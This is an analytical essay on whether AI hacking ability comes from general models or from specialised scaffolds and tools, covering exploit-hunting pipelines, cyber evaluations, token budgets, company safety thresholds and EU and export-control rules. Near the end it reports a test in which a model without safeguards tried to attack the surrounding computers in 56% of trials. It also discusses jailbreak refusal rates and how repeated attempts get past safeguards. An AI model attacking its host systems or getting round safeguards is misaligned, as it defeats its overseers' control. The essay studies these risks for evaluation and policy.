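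| Model | Whole file: flaw was the main finding | Whole file: flaw was a secondary finding | Function alone: flaw recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The models' main finding was right in 2 of 40 attempts on the whole file, and in 34 of 40 on the function alone. The figure of 34 may be slightly high, because Semgrep's text reports no successes for DeepSeek R1. On the whole OpenBSD file, the models ranked the right function first in 1 of 40 attempts. One file is a tiny part of an operating system, so searching all the code would be even harder.

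This undercuts the popular reading of AISLE's study, that anyone could have found Anthropic's flaws with a cheap model. It also gives some support to AISLE's broader argument, because if narrowing a file to a function makes that much difference, a system that narrows well is valuable. Semgrep reports that selecting suspicious code with ordinary analysis software and then asking the model about it consistently beat asking about whole files. Semgrep sells such software, so it has an interest in this result.

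The test is weak evidence of how far ahead Mythos Preview was, because Semgrep did not run that model under the same conditions. Eight attempts are also very few compared with the thousand runs Anthropic used on OpenBSD, where its model could run the code to check its guesses. A model that found a flaw in 1% of attempts would fail eight times in a row 92% of the time (0.99⁸ ≈ 0.92), but would probably succeed within a few hundred attempts.

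AISLE's best evidence about whole codebases comes from curl, where Mythos Preview had found one low-severity flaw. Fort reports that AISLE searched curl afterwards and found six more flaws that received official vulnerability numbers, including the oldest ever found in the project. Nobody had published these flaws beforehand, and a stronger model had just searched the same code.

However, the two searches may have differed in budget as well as design, and a second searcher with different methods will often find something the first one missed. Fort also writes that Mythos has no significant lead over cheaper models "purposefully finetuned for the task" and placed in a good system. Fine-tuning changes the model, so on his account part of the advantage comes from the model, not only the scaffold.

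Okta, a company that makes login software, came closer to varying only the system. Its *Hunting Vulnerabilities Using Frontier Models* (2026) describes four pipelines, each with a different sequence of steps, which scanned hundreds of code repositories. Okta found that different sequences tended to turn up different types of vulnerability. The choice of model doesn't explain this, because Okta ran every pipeline with both an OpenAI cyber model and Mythos. Okta accepted that running all four would produce duplicate findings and possibly more false alarms.

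### What false alarms cost

An invented example shows why false alarms matter so much in a large codebase. Suppose a program has 100,000 functions, of which 10 contain a flaw. A model examines every function and reports all 10 flawed ones, so its detection is perfect. It also wrongly reports a share f of the 99,990 sound functions. For each real flaw, a reviewer then has to read

(10 + 99,990 × f) / 10 reports.

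The last column assumes that each report takes 15 minutes to check.

| False alarm rate | Total reports | Reports read per real flaw | Reviewing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,005 | about 5,000 | 12,500 hours |
| 1% | about 1,010 | 101 | 250 hours |
| 0.01% | about 20 | 2 | 5 hours |

At a false alarm rate of 50%, one reviewer would need more than six years to check the reports. Even a rate of 1% means a hundred false alarms for each useful report. AISLE's original FreeBSD test contained only flawed functions, so it would give all three models the same perfect score.

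Suppose the system also has a checker that runs the code and accepts a report only if an agent can write an input that triggers the suspected flaw while a sanitizer is running. Suppose the agent manages this for 8 of the 10 real flaws, and that 1 in 1,000 false reports also passes, perhaps because the agent set up the program in a way no real user would. At the 50% rate, the number of reports to review falls from 50,005 to about 58, or roughly 7 for each real flaw among them. At the 1% rate, it falls from 1,010 to about 9.

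The checker loses two real flaws, and in the worst case it has to run tens of thousands of attempts. But those attempts use computer time, which is usually much cheaper than a specialist's time. According to InfoQ (2026), security researcher Thomas Ptacek sees this as the main difference between agents and older tools. Static analysers produce long lists of hypothetical bugs for people to check, and fuzzers produce unexplained crashes that can go unresolved for months. An agent can form a hypothesis, test it and explain how an attacker's input would reach the flaw.

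The checker belongs to the surrounding system, which favours AISLE's argument. But the figure of 8 out of 10 also depends heavily on the model, because the agent has to work out how to reach the function from outside the program and what input to send it. AISLE's tests did not measure this skill. A model that can spot a flaw in an isolated function may lack it, and the checker would then reject its true reports along with the false ones.

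### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

OpenAI built a pipeline around such checks and used it on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November 2026, reports one run that cost about $1.2 million in model fees. The agents looked for flaws that let an attacker who already has a limited account on a machine take full control of it.

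*OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (Leong, 2026) describes how the agents divided the work. The counts come from *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (Radar Digital, 2026).

| Stage | What the agents did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Scouts chose code worth auditing, and analysts read it for suspicious logic | 2,308 suspected flaws |
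| Validation | Triage agents tried to reproduce each flaw in an isolated virtual machine | 1,724 reproduced |
| Exploitability assessment | Exploit agents tried to gain full control with standard defences switched on | 1,169 exploits, covering 948 distinct flaws |
| Patching | Agents drafted repairs for people to review | 948 proposed patches |

The scouts narrowed the search, which AISLE had done by hand. According to OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026), a Russian-language news report, they cut it to 2.8 million lines, or 7% of the Linux kernel's code. The analysts could then focus on that part, but the search would miss any flaws in the other 93%.

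Validation removed 584 suspected flaws, about a quarter of the total, before a person had to look at them. Some were probably real flaws that the agents could not trigger. Of the suspected flaws that the agents reproduced, 55% led to full control. Another 291 proofs showed that a flaw could leak information. OpenAI merged exploits that relied on the same flaw, reducing 1,169 exploits to 948 flaws.

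The exploits worked on a standard Linux distribution. OpenNET reports that 21 of them also gained full control in the more restricted environment of kernelCTF, a Google contest, and 25 others leaked information there. The 21 are a small share of the total, but people had demonstrated only 26 successful exploits of this kind in the contest during 2026.

People still had to review the results before sending them to the kernel's maintainers. After ten days of running and analysis, 61 of the kernel flaws had fixes, another 43 fixes were in preparation and 299 flaws were under public discussion. Radar Digital notes that these figures include independent work by Linux developers. The maintainers were already short of time, and Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* reports that they describe themselves as "completely overwhelmed" by the number of officially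 recorded flaws. Forwarding every suspected flaw would have added to their workload.

### A stronger model in the same kind of pipeline

OpenAI had already searched the kernel in July 2026 with its general model GPT-5.6 Sol. News reports differ on which model it used in October. OpenNET names GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-Cyber, while Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026), which quotes Axios, names GPT-6 Cyber. GPT-6 Cyber better fits Radar Digital's description of a cyber model that OpenAI had not released at the time of the run.

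| Run | Distinct flaws exploited | Model fees | Cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 166 | $513,690 | about $3,090 |
| GPT-6 Cyber, October | 948 | $1.21 million | about $1,280 |

The October run exploited 5.7 times as many flaws as the July run and cost 2.4 times as much. At July's cost per flaw, October's $1.21 million would have paid for about 390 flaws, so a bigger budget explains only part of the increase. That estimate is probably too high, because a longer search with the same model would have used up the easier flaws first, and developers had spent three more months fixing the kernel.

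OpenAI presents this under the heading "Stronger models find more vulnerabilities". If the system mattered far more than the model, changing the model should have made little difference, so the comparison is evidence against the strongest version of AISLE's claim. The comparison is loose, though, because OpenAI's engineers may have improved the pipeline between July and October, and Radar Digital's account does not rule this out. GPT-6 Cyber also differs from Sol in generation and cyber training, and it probably refuses less, which matters because a model that refused to write exploits would do badly in any pipeline.

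The comparison also doesn't measure what the pipeline added. To measure that, OpenAI would have to give GPT-6 Cyber the kernel, a simple scaffold such as the one Carlini and colleagues used, and the same $1.2 million. A modern agent might choose promising files and test suspected bugs itself, without separate scouts and triage agents. In that case, the pipeline's main contribution would be to organise thousands of runs and remove duplicates. This work is useful in a search of this size, but it takes less security expertise than AISLE's argument implies.

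### An agent that builds its own fuzzing setup

AISLE's argument assumes that experts build the system and the model works inside it. In July 2026, Trail of Bits reported a case in which the model built much of the system. The firm was working with OpenAI to find and fix flaws in more than 30 open-source projects. Its engineers asked the model to look for a particular class of dangerous bug in one of these projects, the compression library zlib, and described the work in *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day*.

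The engineers did not tell the model how to look for bugs. Earlier models with the same goal usually read the code and reported whatever seemed suspicious, with mediocre results. GPT-5.5-Cyber instead built a fuzzing setup and spent several hours adding to it, on the grounds that reading would be a poor use of tokens when so many people had already reviewed zlib.

The agent compiled zlib with sanitizers and collected starting inputs from the library's existing tests. It wrote harnesses for about a dozen entry points and built variants of the library that contain code the normal version leaves out. Its most productive harness put the library into legitimate but unusual states that zlib's existing OSS-Fuzz harness did not create.

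The agent also rejected some of its own findings. Early on, it found a real crash but recorded it as unreachable, because it could happen only if another program used zlib in an extremely unlikely way. It later found several more serious problems, which Trail of Bits was still reporting privately to the maintainers when it published its account. The firm estimates that a skilled researcher would have needed weeks to build the same setup.

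People contributed more than the headline suggests. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* says that engineers set the objectives and refined the prompts, although it describes their guidance as limited. Trail of Bits attributes the good results partly to strict rules about what counted as a reportable flaw. It warns that without such rules, an agent will confidently report many worthless findings, such as crashes that occur only when someone misuses the library. The security company Netskope had a similar experience with the same model. Its *Teaching OpenAI 5.5 to Hunt Memory Corruption Bugs* reports that the model could rebuild an outdated harness and was strongest when people gave it a narrow part of the system to inspect.

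GPT-5.5-Cyber also had extra cyber training. Trail of Bits did not report a run with plain GPT-5.5, so it is unclear whether the general model would have chosen fuzzing or built the setup equally well. Plain GPT-5.5 can write a fuzzing harness, which is an ordinary short program. Deciding that fuzzing suited zlib and knowing which crashes to ignore were the more specialised parts.

### When the model can supply the tool

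The zlib case makes it harder to divide the credit between narrow tools and general ability. The agent used fuzzers and sanitizers that security engineers had spent years developing, and it chose them because it expected reading the code alone to fail. Removing the fuzzer in an ablation might have eliminated nearly all the findings, but so might removing the model, because nobody would then have built the new harnesses. If both parts are necessary, each can appear to deserve all the credit, and their shares will add up to more than 100%.

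Less of the expertise now has to come from specialists. Specialists spent years building Mechanical Phish and the 2025 finalists' systems, and outsiders had great trouble running the finalists' code. An agent that builds a new setup for each target avoids much of that difficulty because it doesn't need to adapt someone else's cloud installation and can throw its own work away afterwards.

This also means that expert-built advantages don't last as long. A workflow that makes up for a model's weaknesses is valuable until a new model no longer has them, and it can then get in the way, as Incalmo's fixed list of tasks did on the university network. Fuzzers and sanitizers have stayed useful longer because they run a program millions of times and detect exactly when a memory error occurs, which a language model can't do efficiently through more reasoning.

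Trail of Bits concludes that custom fuzzing no longer takes much expertise, for attackers or defenders. It expects skilled researchers to save weeks on each new target, and low-skilled attackers to be able to start and supervise an agent. The zlib work supports the first prediction fairly directly, but the second goes beyond the evidence because the people supervising this agent were specialists who knew which findings to reject.

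An attacker might manage with less judgement than a defender needs. A defender who sends maintainers a hundred bad reports wastes their time and loses their trust, whereas an attacker can discard bad leads without telling anyone and can test exploits on a private copy of the target. The checker in the invented example would do much of the sorting between good and bad leads.

Keeping a specialised hacking tool secret offers less protection than it used to if people can get a model that can rebuild it. Access to the model and the money to run it at scale matter more. OpenAI's Linux search cost $1.2 million, which few criminals would spend on a single project, but an attacker needs only one working exploit, and the search produced 948 at an average cost of about $1,280 each.

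Fort and Trail of Bits appear to disagree about whether a security company's system gives it a lasting advantage because they are talking about different parts of the work. Trail of Bits says the advantage from knowing how to set up a fuzzing campaign has mostly disappeared. Fort says the lasting advantage is in the whole system, which also includes choosing targets, rejecting false alarms and earning the trust of maintainers. Trail of Bits itself calls discipline about what to report the hard part.

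## What each answer means for evaluations

AI companies and government institutes mostly test models. They give a model hacking tasks, score it, and use the score to help decide which safeguards it needs. This works well if the model supplies most of the offensive ability. If specialised tools supply it, or if models and tools achieve much more together than apart, the score can be badly misleading.

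### What evaluators would need to test

If offensive ability comes mainly from narrow systems, tests of general models miss it. Mechanical Phish contained no language model, so no model test would have flagged it. Evaluators would have to track new exploit generators, fuzzers and scaffolds, and test complete systems in the form an attacker would use.

That is a lot of work. Outsiders struggled to run most of the systems from DARPA's 2025 contest, and a scaffold's abilities can change when someone connects a different model, so ten scaffolds and ten models make 100 combinations to test. But some real attacks fit this pattern. The attackers the NCSC observed in autumn 2026 used security-testing software, often with cheap open models, so evaluators would learn little about them by testing the leading companies' newest models.

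If offensive cyber capability comes from general ability, every model that is clearly stronger than earlier ones needs a cyber test, including models sold for office work. Claude Opus 5 wrote about six times as many exploits as its predecessor in Anthropic's Firefox test, although Anthropic says it did not deliberately train the model on cyber tasks. A developer that tested only its security products would have missed this increase.

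Running such tests is fairly cheap. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* puts the average cost of one long attempt at about $10. At that price, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550. Building the tests takes much longer than running them. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and Constantin reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra there in four days.

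Testing each model once isn't enough. A newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview did better on AISI's ranges, and AISI noted that capability can jump without a new release. A score therefore describes one checkpoint, and a product name can cover several. Developers also need results before release. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra. It released the model almost four weeks later, after using the time to strengthen its safeguards.

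If the danger comes from combinations, a model's score is only a lower bound on what an attacker could do with it. An attacker may have a better scaffold, more tools, a bigger budget or a version of the model that refuses less, and each of these can change the result a lot.

### Scores that rise with the token budget

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how scores change as models use more tokens. Their cyber data covered ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and five models on the cyber range The Last Ones, with up to 100 million.

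To judge whether a score had levelled off, they estimated how fast it was still rising at the end of the budget:

g = [y(B) − y(B/2)] / log₁₀ 2

Here y(B) is the score at the full budget B, and y(B/2) is the score at half that budget. g is the number of points the score would gain from ten times as many tokens if each doubling kept adding the same number of points. For example, a model that solved 60% of the tasks with 25 million tokens and 63% with 50 million would have a g of 3/0.301, or about 10 points.

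McFadyen and colleagues treated a g below 1 as a sign that performance was levelling off. On the capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models had a g above 1, so even 50 million tokens did not show the most that any of them could do.

On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens, including the earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview. The oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had levelled off at a low score, and the newest, the later checkpoint of Mythos Preview, had levelled off at a high one. The later checkpoint had less room to improve because an attempt can complete at most 32 steps.

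Larger budgets don't help with every task. On SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, nearly doubling the largest commonly used budget raised the score by only 0.3 percentage points. AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work. Hacking often allows this, because an agent can usually see whether an exploit worked.

In AISI's joint study with Irregular, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI illustrates this with a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is a 25-fold increase in budget, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. Adding another 5.4 points would require doubling the budget again, to 100 million tokens per attempt. About 8% of the tasks in AISI's part of the study were solved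 only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

Small token budgets especially understate a model's ability to complete the longest tasks. AISI found that the computing an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. No model completed The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

AISI also estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that the model completes with an 80% success rate. For the best models, the estimate is roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. The second figure is less certain because it exceeds 12 hours, which AISI had earlier given as the length of the longest task in the suite.

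The token budget also affects how fast models seem to be improving. Among models released over the previous year, the estimated trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. A government that tracks progress with a small fixed budget would therefore underestimate both current capability and how fast it is improving.

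### Where an evaluator should stop

Evaluators can't increase budgets forever. Irregular proposes tracking the cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeed. The figures below are invented and assume that each of 20 attempts uses its full budget.

| Limit per attempt | Successes in 20 attempts | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 1 | $40 |
| $10 | 8 | $25 |
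| $50 | 10 | $100 |

AISI suggests that evaluators look for the most economical spending limit, which here is $10. That limit suits an attacker who wants many cheap successes, but it is a poor place to stop when testing whether a model can do something dangerous at all. Two successes appeared only at the $50 limit, and an attacker with a valuable target might willingly pay $100 for one of them.

AISI plans to look for a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether a model stops reaching harder tasks as the budget grows. Until evaluators can reliably find that point, published scores need to be reported with their budgets, because a strong model that ran out of tokens could solve the same 30% of tasks as a weak model that had plenty.

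### What $36 of computing added

An attacker can also use computing power to improve an agent. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) estimated how much a small amount of computing power could improve an agent without help from experts or a stronger model. They used an open model with 32 billion parameters and 36 capture-the-flag tasks from a contest for high-school students.

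The basic agent solved 58% of the tasks on a single attempt. The researchers then used eight hours on one high-end graphics processor, which cost less than $36, to improve its performance by more than 40% in relative terms, which implies a success rate of at least 81%.

Part of that increase came from allowing more attempts. Repeated attempts are realistic when an attacker has a private copy of the target and can start again after each failure, but less realistic against a live network, where a failed login may lock an account or alert someone. Wei and colleagues found that small budgets helped much less when the attacker had only one chance.

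The tasks were easy and the model is now old, so the 40% figure is little evidence of what the best models of late 2026 can do. But the experiment shows why evaluators cannot treat an unmodified open model's score as the limit of what its users can achieve. Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators at least increase the number and length of attempts until the score stops improving, and publish evidence that it has stopped.

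### Tests that models outgrow

Cyber benchmarks are saturating quickly. Cybench, from 2024, lasted about two years, and ExploitBench, from 2026, lasted only months. By September, GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested, although it may have memorized some of the flaws.

SRE-Bench quickly became too easy. It asks models to work out how compiled programs function without the source code, using 19 programs written privately so that no model could have seen them. OpenAI adopted the benchmark in Astra's system card and reported there that Astra had solved 99.2% of the tasks when given four tries at each, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also retired two older tests, an internal capture-the-flag set and CVE-Bench, because models had become too good at them.

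AISI's suite of short cyber tasks has a similar problem. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a low limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI explains that without this limit, models succeed so often that it cannot calculate their time horizons. The limit keeps the suite usable for comparing models over time, but it also holds back the strongest models, so the resulting score is unsuitable as an estimate of the danger.

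Developers often want to use an evaluation to claim that a model is safe because it lacks a skill. A saturated test can no longer support that claim, though it can still show that a model is capable. Harder tests are not yet saturated. Astra broke into 10 of the 22 targets in OpenAI's new Sandbox Bench, while Sol broke into one. Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges in Irregular's FrontierCyber.

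These harder tests use real, current software, which makes the results more meaningful but harder for outsiders to check. All but one of the flaws in Sandbox Bench were zero-days, so OpenAI is withholding the names of the affected programs while their maintainers work on fixes. As models improve, the most important evidence about them is therefore becoming less public.

### A two-by-two design

Evaluators need to know how much of a score comes from the model and how much from the scaffold. A simple experiment can measure both. It takes a general model and a cyber-specific version built on the same base, and runs each in a simple scaffold and an expert one. All four combinations get the same tasks and the same spending limit. These scores are invented:

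| | Simple scaffold | Expert scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| General model | 30% | 50% |
| Cyber-specific model | 40% | 75% |

The expert scaffold adds 20 points to the general model's score and 35 to the cyber-specific model's, an average of 27.5. Cyber training adds 10 points with the simple scaffold and 25 with the expert one, an average of 17.5.

The interaction measures whether the two improvements help each other. If they simply added up, the last cell would be 30 + 20 + 10 = 60%. It is 75%, so the interaction is 15 points:

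interaction = 75 − 50 − 40 + 30 = 15

An evaluator who tested only the general model in a simple scaffold would report 30%, although the adapted version can reach 75% in the right system. An evaluator who tested each improvement separately would expect the two together to reach 60%, and would find the other 15 points only by testing the adapted model in that system (the fourth cell).

Small experiments can't measure an interaction well. With 100 independent attempts in each cell, the standard error of the interaction is about 9.4 points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 33 points, and the apparent interaction could be due to chance. With 400 attempts per cell, the interval narrows to between about 6 and 24 points. Using the same tasks in all four cells should also help, because differences in difficulty then partly cancel out.

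Because scores cannot go above 100%, easy tasks can also make the result negative even when the scaffold and the training do not interfere with each other. Suppose the four scores were 80%, 92%, 90% and 97%, in the same order as in the table. The calculation gives 97 − 92 − 90 + 80 = −5. But the scaffold alone cuts failures from 20% to 8%, a reduction of 60%, and cyber training alone halves them to 10%. Applying both reductions would leave 20 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 4%, slightly more than the 3% that remain when the two are combined.

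Refusals can also make cyber training look more or less effective than it is, so evaluators should test versions of the models without trained refusals, or at least publish how often each model refused.

Public results cover all four cells, but never in one experiment:

| | Simple scaffold | Expert scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| General model | GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym | Claude Sonnet 4 in Incalmo; GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's July search of Linux |
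| Cyber-specific model | GPT-5.5-Cyber on ExploitGym | Probably GPT-6 Cyber in OpenAI's October search of Linux |

The two ExploitGym scores can be compared within the left column, although refusals may explain part of the difference. The two Linux searches can be compared within the right column, but they used models from different generations. The Incalmo paper compares scaffolds using the same model, which covers the top row. These results come from different tasks, so they can't be combined to calculate an interaction.

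OpenAI could fill the gap by running GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber on the same version of Linux, each once in a plain coding tool and once in its search pipeline, with equal spending. This would still not fully test whether general ability is the source, because both models share a general base that contributes to all four scores. Measuring that contribution would require repeating the experiment with an older pair, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and its cyber version. If all four scores rose together between generations and the differences among them stayed small, general ability would be the best explanation.

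### What company thresholds measure

Companies use evaluations to decide when a model needs stronger protection. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for cyber capability. In the version of April 2025, a model is High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it meets either of two conditions, which OpenAI restates in Astra's system card:

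- It can find zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems and write working exploits for them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026 and rated Astra Critical less than seven months later, on 1 September. A Critical rating requires safeguards during development as well as before release.

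The strongest evidence for the rating came from two tests on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and common tools such as debuggers, and supervised it without contributing ideas. Up to 64 copies of Astra worked on parts of the job in Codex, OpenAI's ordinary coding tool. After 29 hours, Astra had broken out of a widely used browser's sandbox, but the experts found that the browser build being tested lacked some of the normal defences. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to the official release. In the second test, it took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

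These tests support the general view more than most tests do, because Codex is not a specialised hacking system. They give weaker support for the word "many" in the first condition, since they covered only one browser and one operating system. OpenAI reached its conclusion by combining the tests with benchmark results and expert judgement. A stricter reading of "hardened" might have led to a different rating, since Irregular saw no fully hardened target compromised.

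In the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the cyber threshold when it gives attackers enough extra help with high-impact attacks to raise the expected harm to a severe scale. Unlike OpenAI's conditions, this threshold depends on what attackers could already do without the model. If free narrow tools already find most of the useful flaws in a kind of software, a model that finds the same ones adds little. The same model could therefore be Critical under OpenAI's framework and below the threshold in Google DeepMind's.

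The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set no cyber threshold for triggering particular safeguards. It listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate with outside experts, and mentioned restricted or staged access as possible responses. Anthropic took that approach with Mythos Preview, limiting access to selected organisations. A policy without a threshold gives the company more freedom to respond to unexpected results, but leaves outsiders with no fixed standard to hold it to. All three companies revise these documents, so the comparison applies to the versions named here.

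The three frameworks commit each company to testing its own models, and none covers a narrow system built by someone else. A security firm that combines a mid-tier model with an excellent scaffold might produce a more dangerous system than any the model's developer tested, without crossing any of the frameworks' thresholds.

### The underlying model and the public release

A developer can release one model in several forms. The underlying model consists of the trained parameters. The public version adds refusals, screening and account monitoring, and the developer may loosen some of these for approved customers.

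Test results often describe a version of a model that most people cannot use. OpenAI notes that its published results for Astra reflect the access it gives vetted defenders, not what the default version allows. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives a similar warning about the Zero Energy results.

Evaluators still need results for the underlying model, because these indicate what a thief could do with a stolen copy and what the model might do when tested without the public safeguards, as in July's Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI later built tests of whether models would attack the surrounding computers when an assigned task was extremely difficult. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, tried to in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did. The danger of a test without safeguards therefore doesn't depend only on the model's skill, and evaluators need strong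 containment in any case.

For the public version, the main question is how hard the safeguards are to get around. On OpenAI's set of prompts designed to trick models into giving cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% and Sol refused 59%. Even Astra's rate is less reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59). Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also screens requests and monitors accounts, which should catch some persistent attackers. Still, the calculation shows that safeguards, like capabilities, need testing at more than one level of attacker effort.

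Anyone who has an open model's parameters can remove the screening software and train away the refusals, so evaluators should treat the underlying model as the released one.

### General and narrow systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act places special duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. Article 3 defines these as models that display significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The duties therefore don't cover a narrow hacking system, however dangerous it is.

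The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines give a rough test for the definition. A model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model above that threshold still doesn't count if it can do only a narrow set of tasks. The guidelines give the example of a large model that only transcribes speech. By the same reasoning, AFL, Mechanical Phish and the small neural network in NEUZZ don't count either.

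The Act's strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which is presumed for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary code of practice, also from July 2025, lists offensive cyber capability as one of four risks that providers should always assess. Under the code, providers should elicit a model's abilities at least as well as likely attackers could, including with suitable scaffolds and tools. This addresses part of the problem with combinations if the evaluator can predict which tools attackers will use.

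Someone who adapts an existing model usually takes on few of these duties. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing used to train the original. CTF-Dojo, which improved open models' hacking scores with only a few hundred training examples, would fall far below that threshold.

Writing a scaffold doesn't make someone a model provider, because a scaffold is not a model. The Act has separate rules for complete AI systems in high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, but it does not list hacking tools as such among those uses. It also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover many of the most capable attackers.

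### Export controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which more than 40 countries coordinate export controls on arms and sensitive technology, added "intrusion software" to its lists in 2013. It defines the term by what the software does. The software must be designed or modified to avoid detection or defeat a computer's defences, and it must either extract or change data, or divert a program so that it runs instructions supplied from outside.

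This definition separates exploits from crashes. An exploit that bypasses memory address randomisation and runs the attacker's code both defeats a defence and runs outside instructions, while an input that only crashes an image library does neither. The definition applies equally whether a person, a solver or a language model wrote the exploit.

The controls mainly cover products specially designed or modified to generate, deliver or control intrusion software. A narrow exploit generator fits that description well, but a general model fits it badly because its developer built it for many purposes. A cyber-specific model is a harder case because its developer modified it for exploit work, among other security tasks.

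The table applies both sets of rules to the kinds of system in this field. Its entries follow from the definitions, which a regulator or court might read differently.

| System | EU duties for general-purpose models | Controls on intrusion software |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzer that only finds crashes | No | No |
| Exploit generator without a language model | No | Probably |
| General model | Yes | Probably not |
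| Cyber-specific version of a general model | Yes, though usually for the original developer only | Unclear |
| Scaffold for finding and exploiting flaws | Only for the provider of the model inside it | Possibly, if designed to generate exploits |

Function-based rules like Wassenaar's cover narrow systems that the EU's duties miss. But Wassenaar's controls do not apply to software in the public domain, so they would not restrict an open-source exploit generator. They also create problems for defenders, who share exploits to show that flaws are real. In 2017, the member countries exempted technical information that people share to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks.

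Export controls are also hard to apply to hosted models. The controls are mainly about transferring software or technical knowledge across a border, and they focus on the tools that generate exploits rather than the exploits. When a customer abroad gets an exploit from a hosted model, the exploit crosses the border but the model stays on the company's servers.
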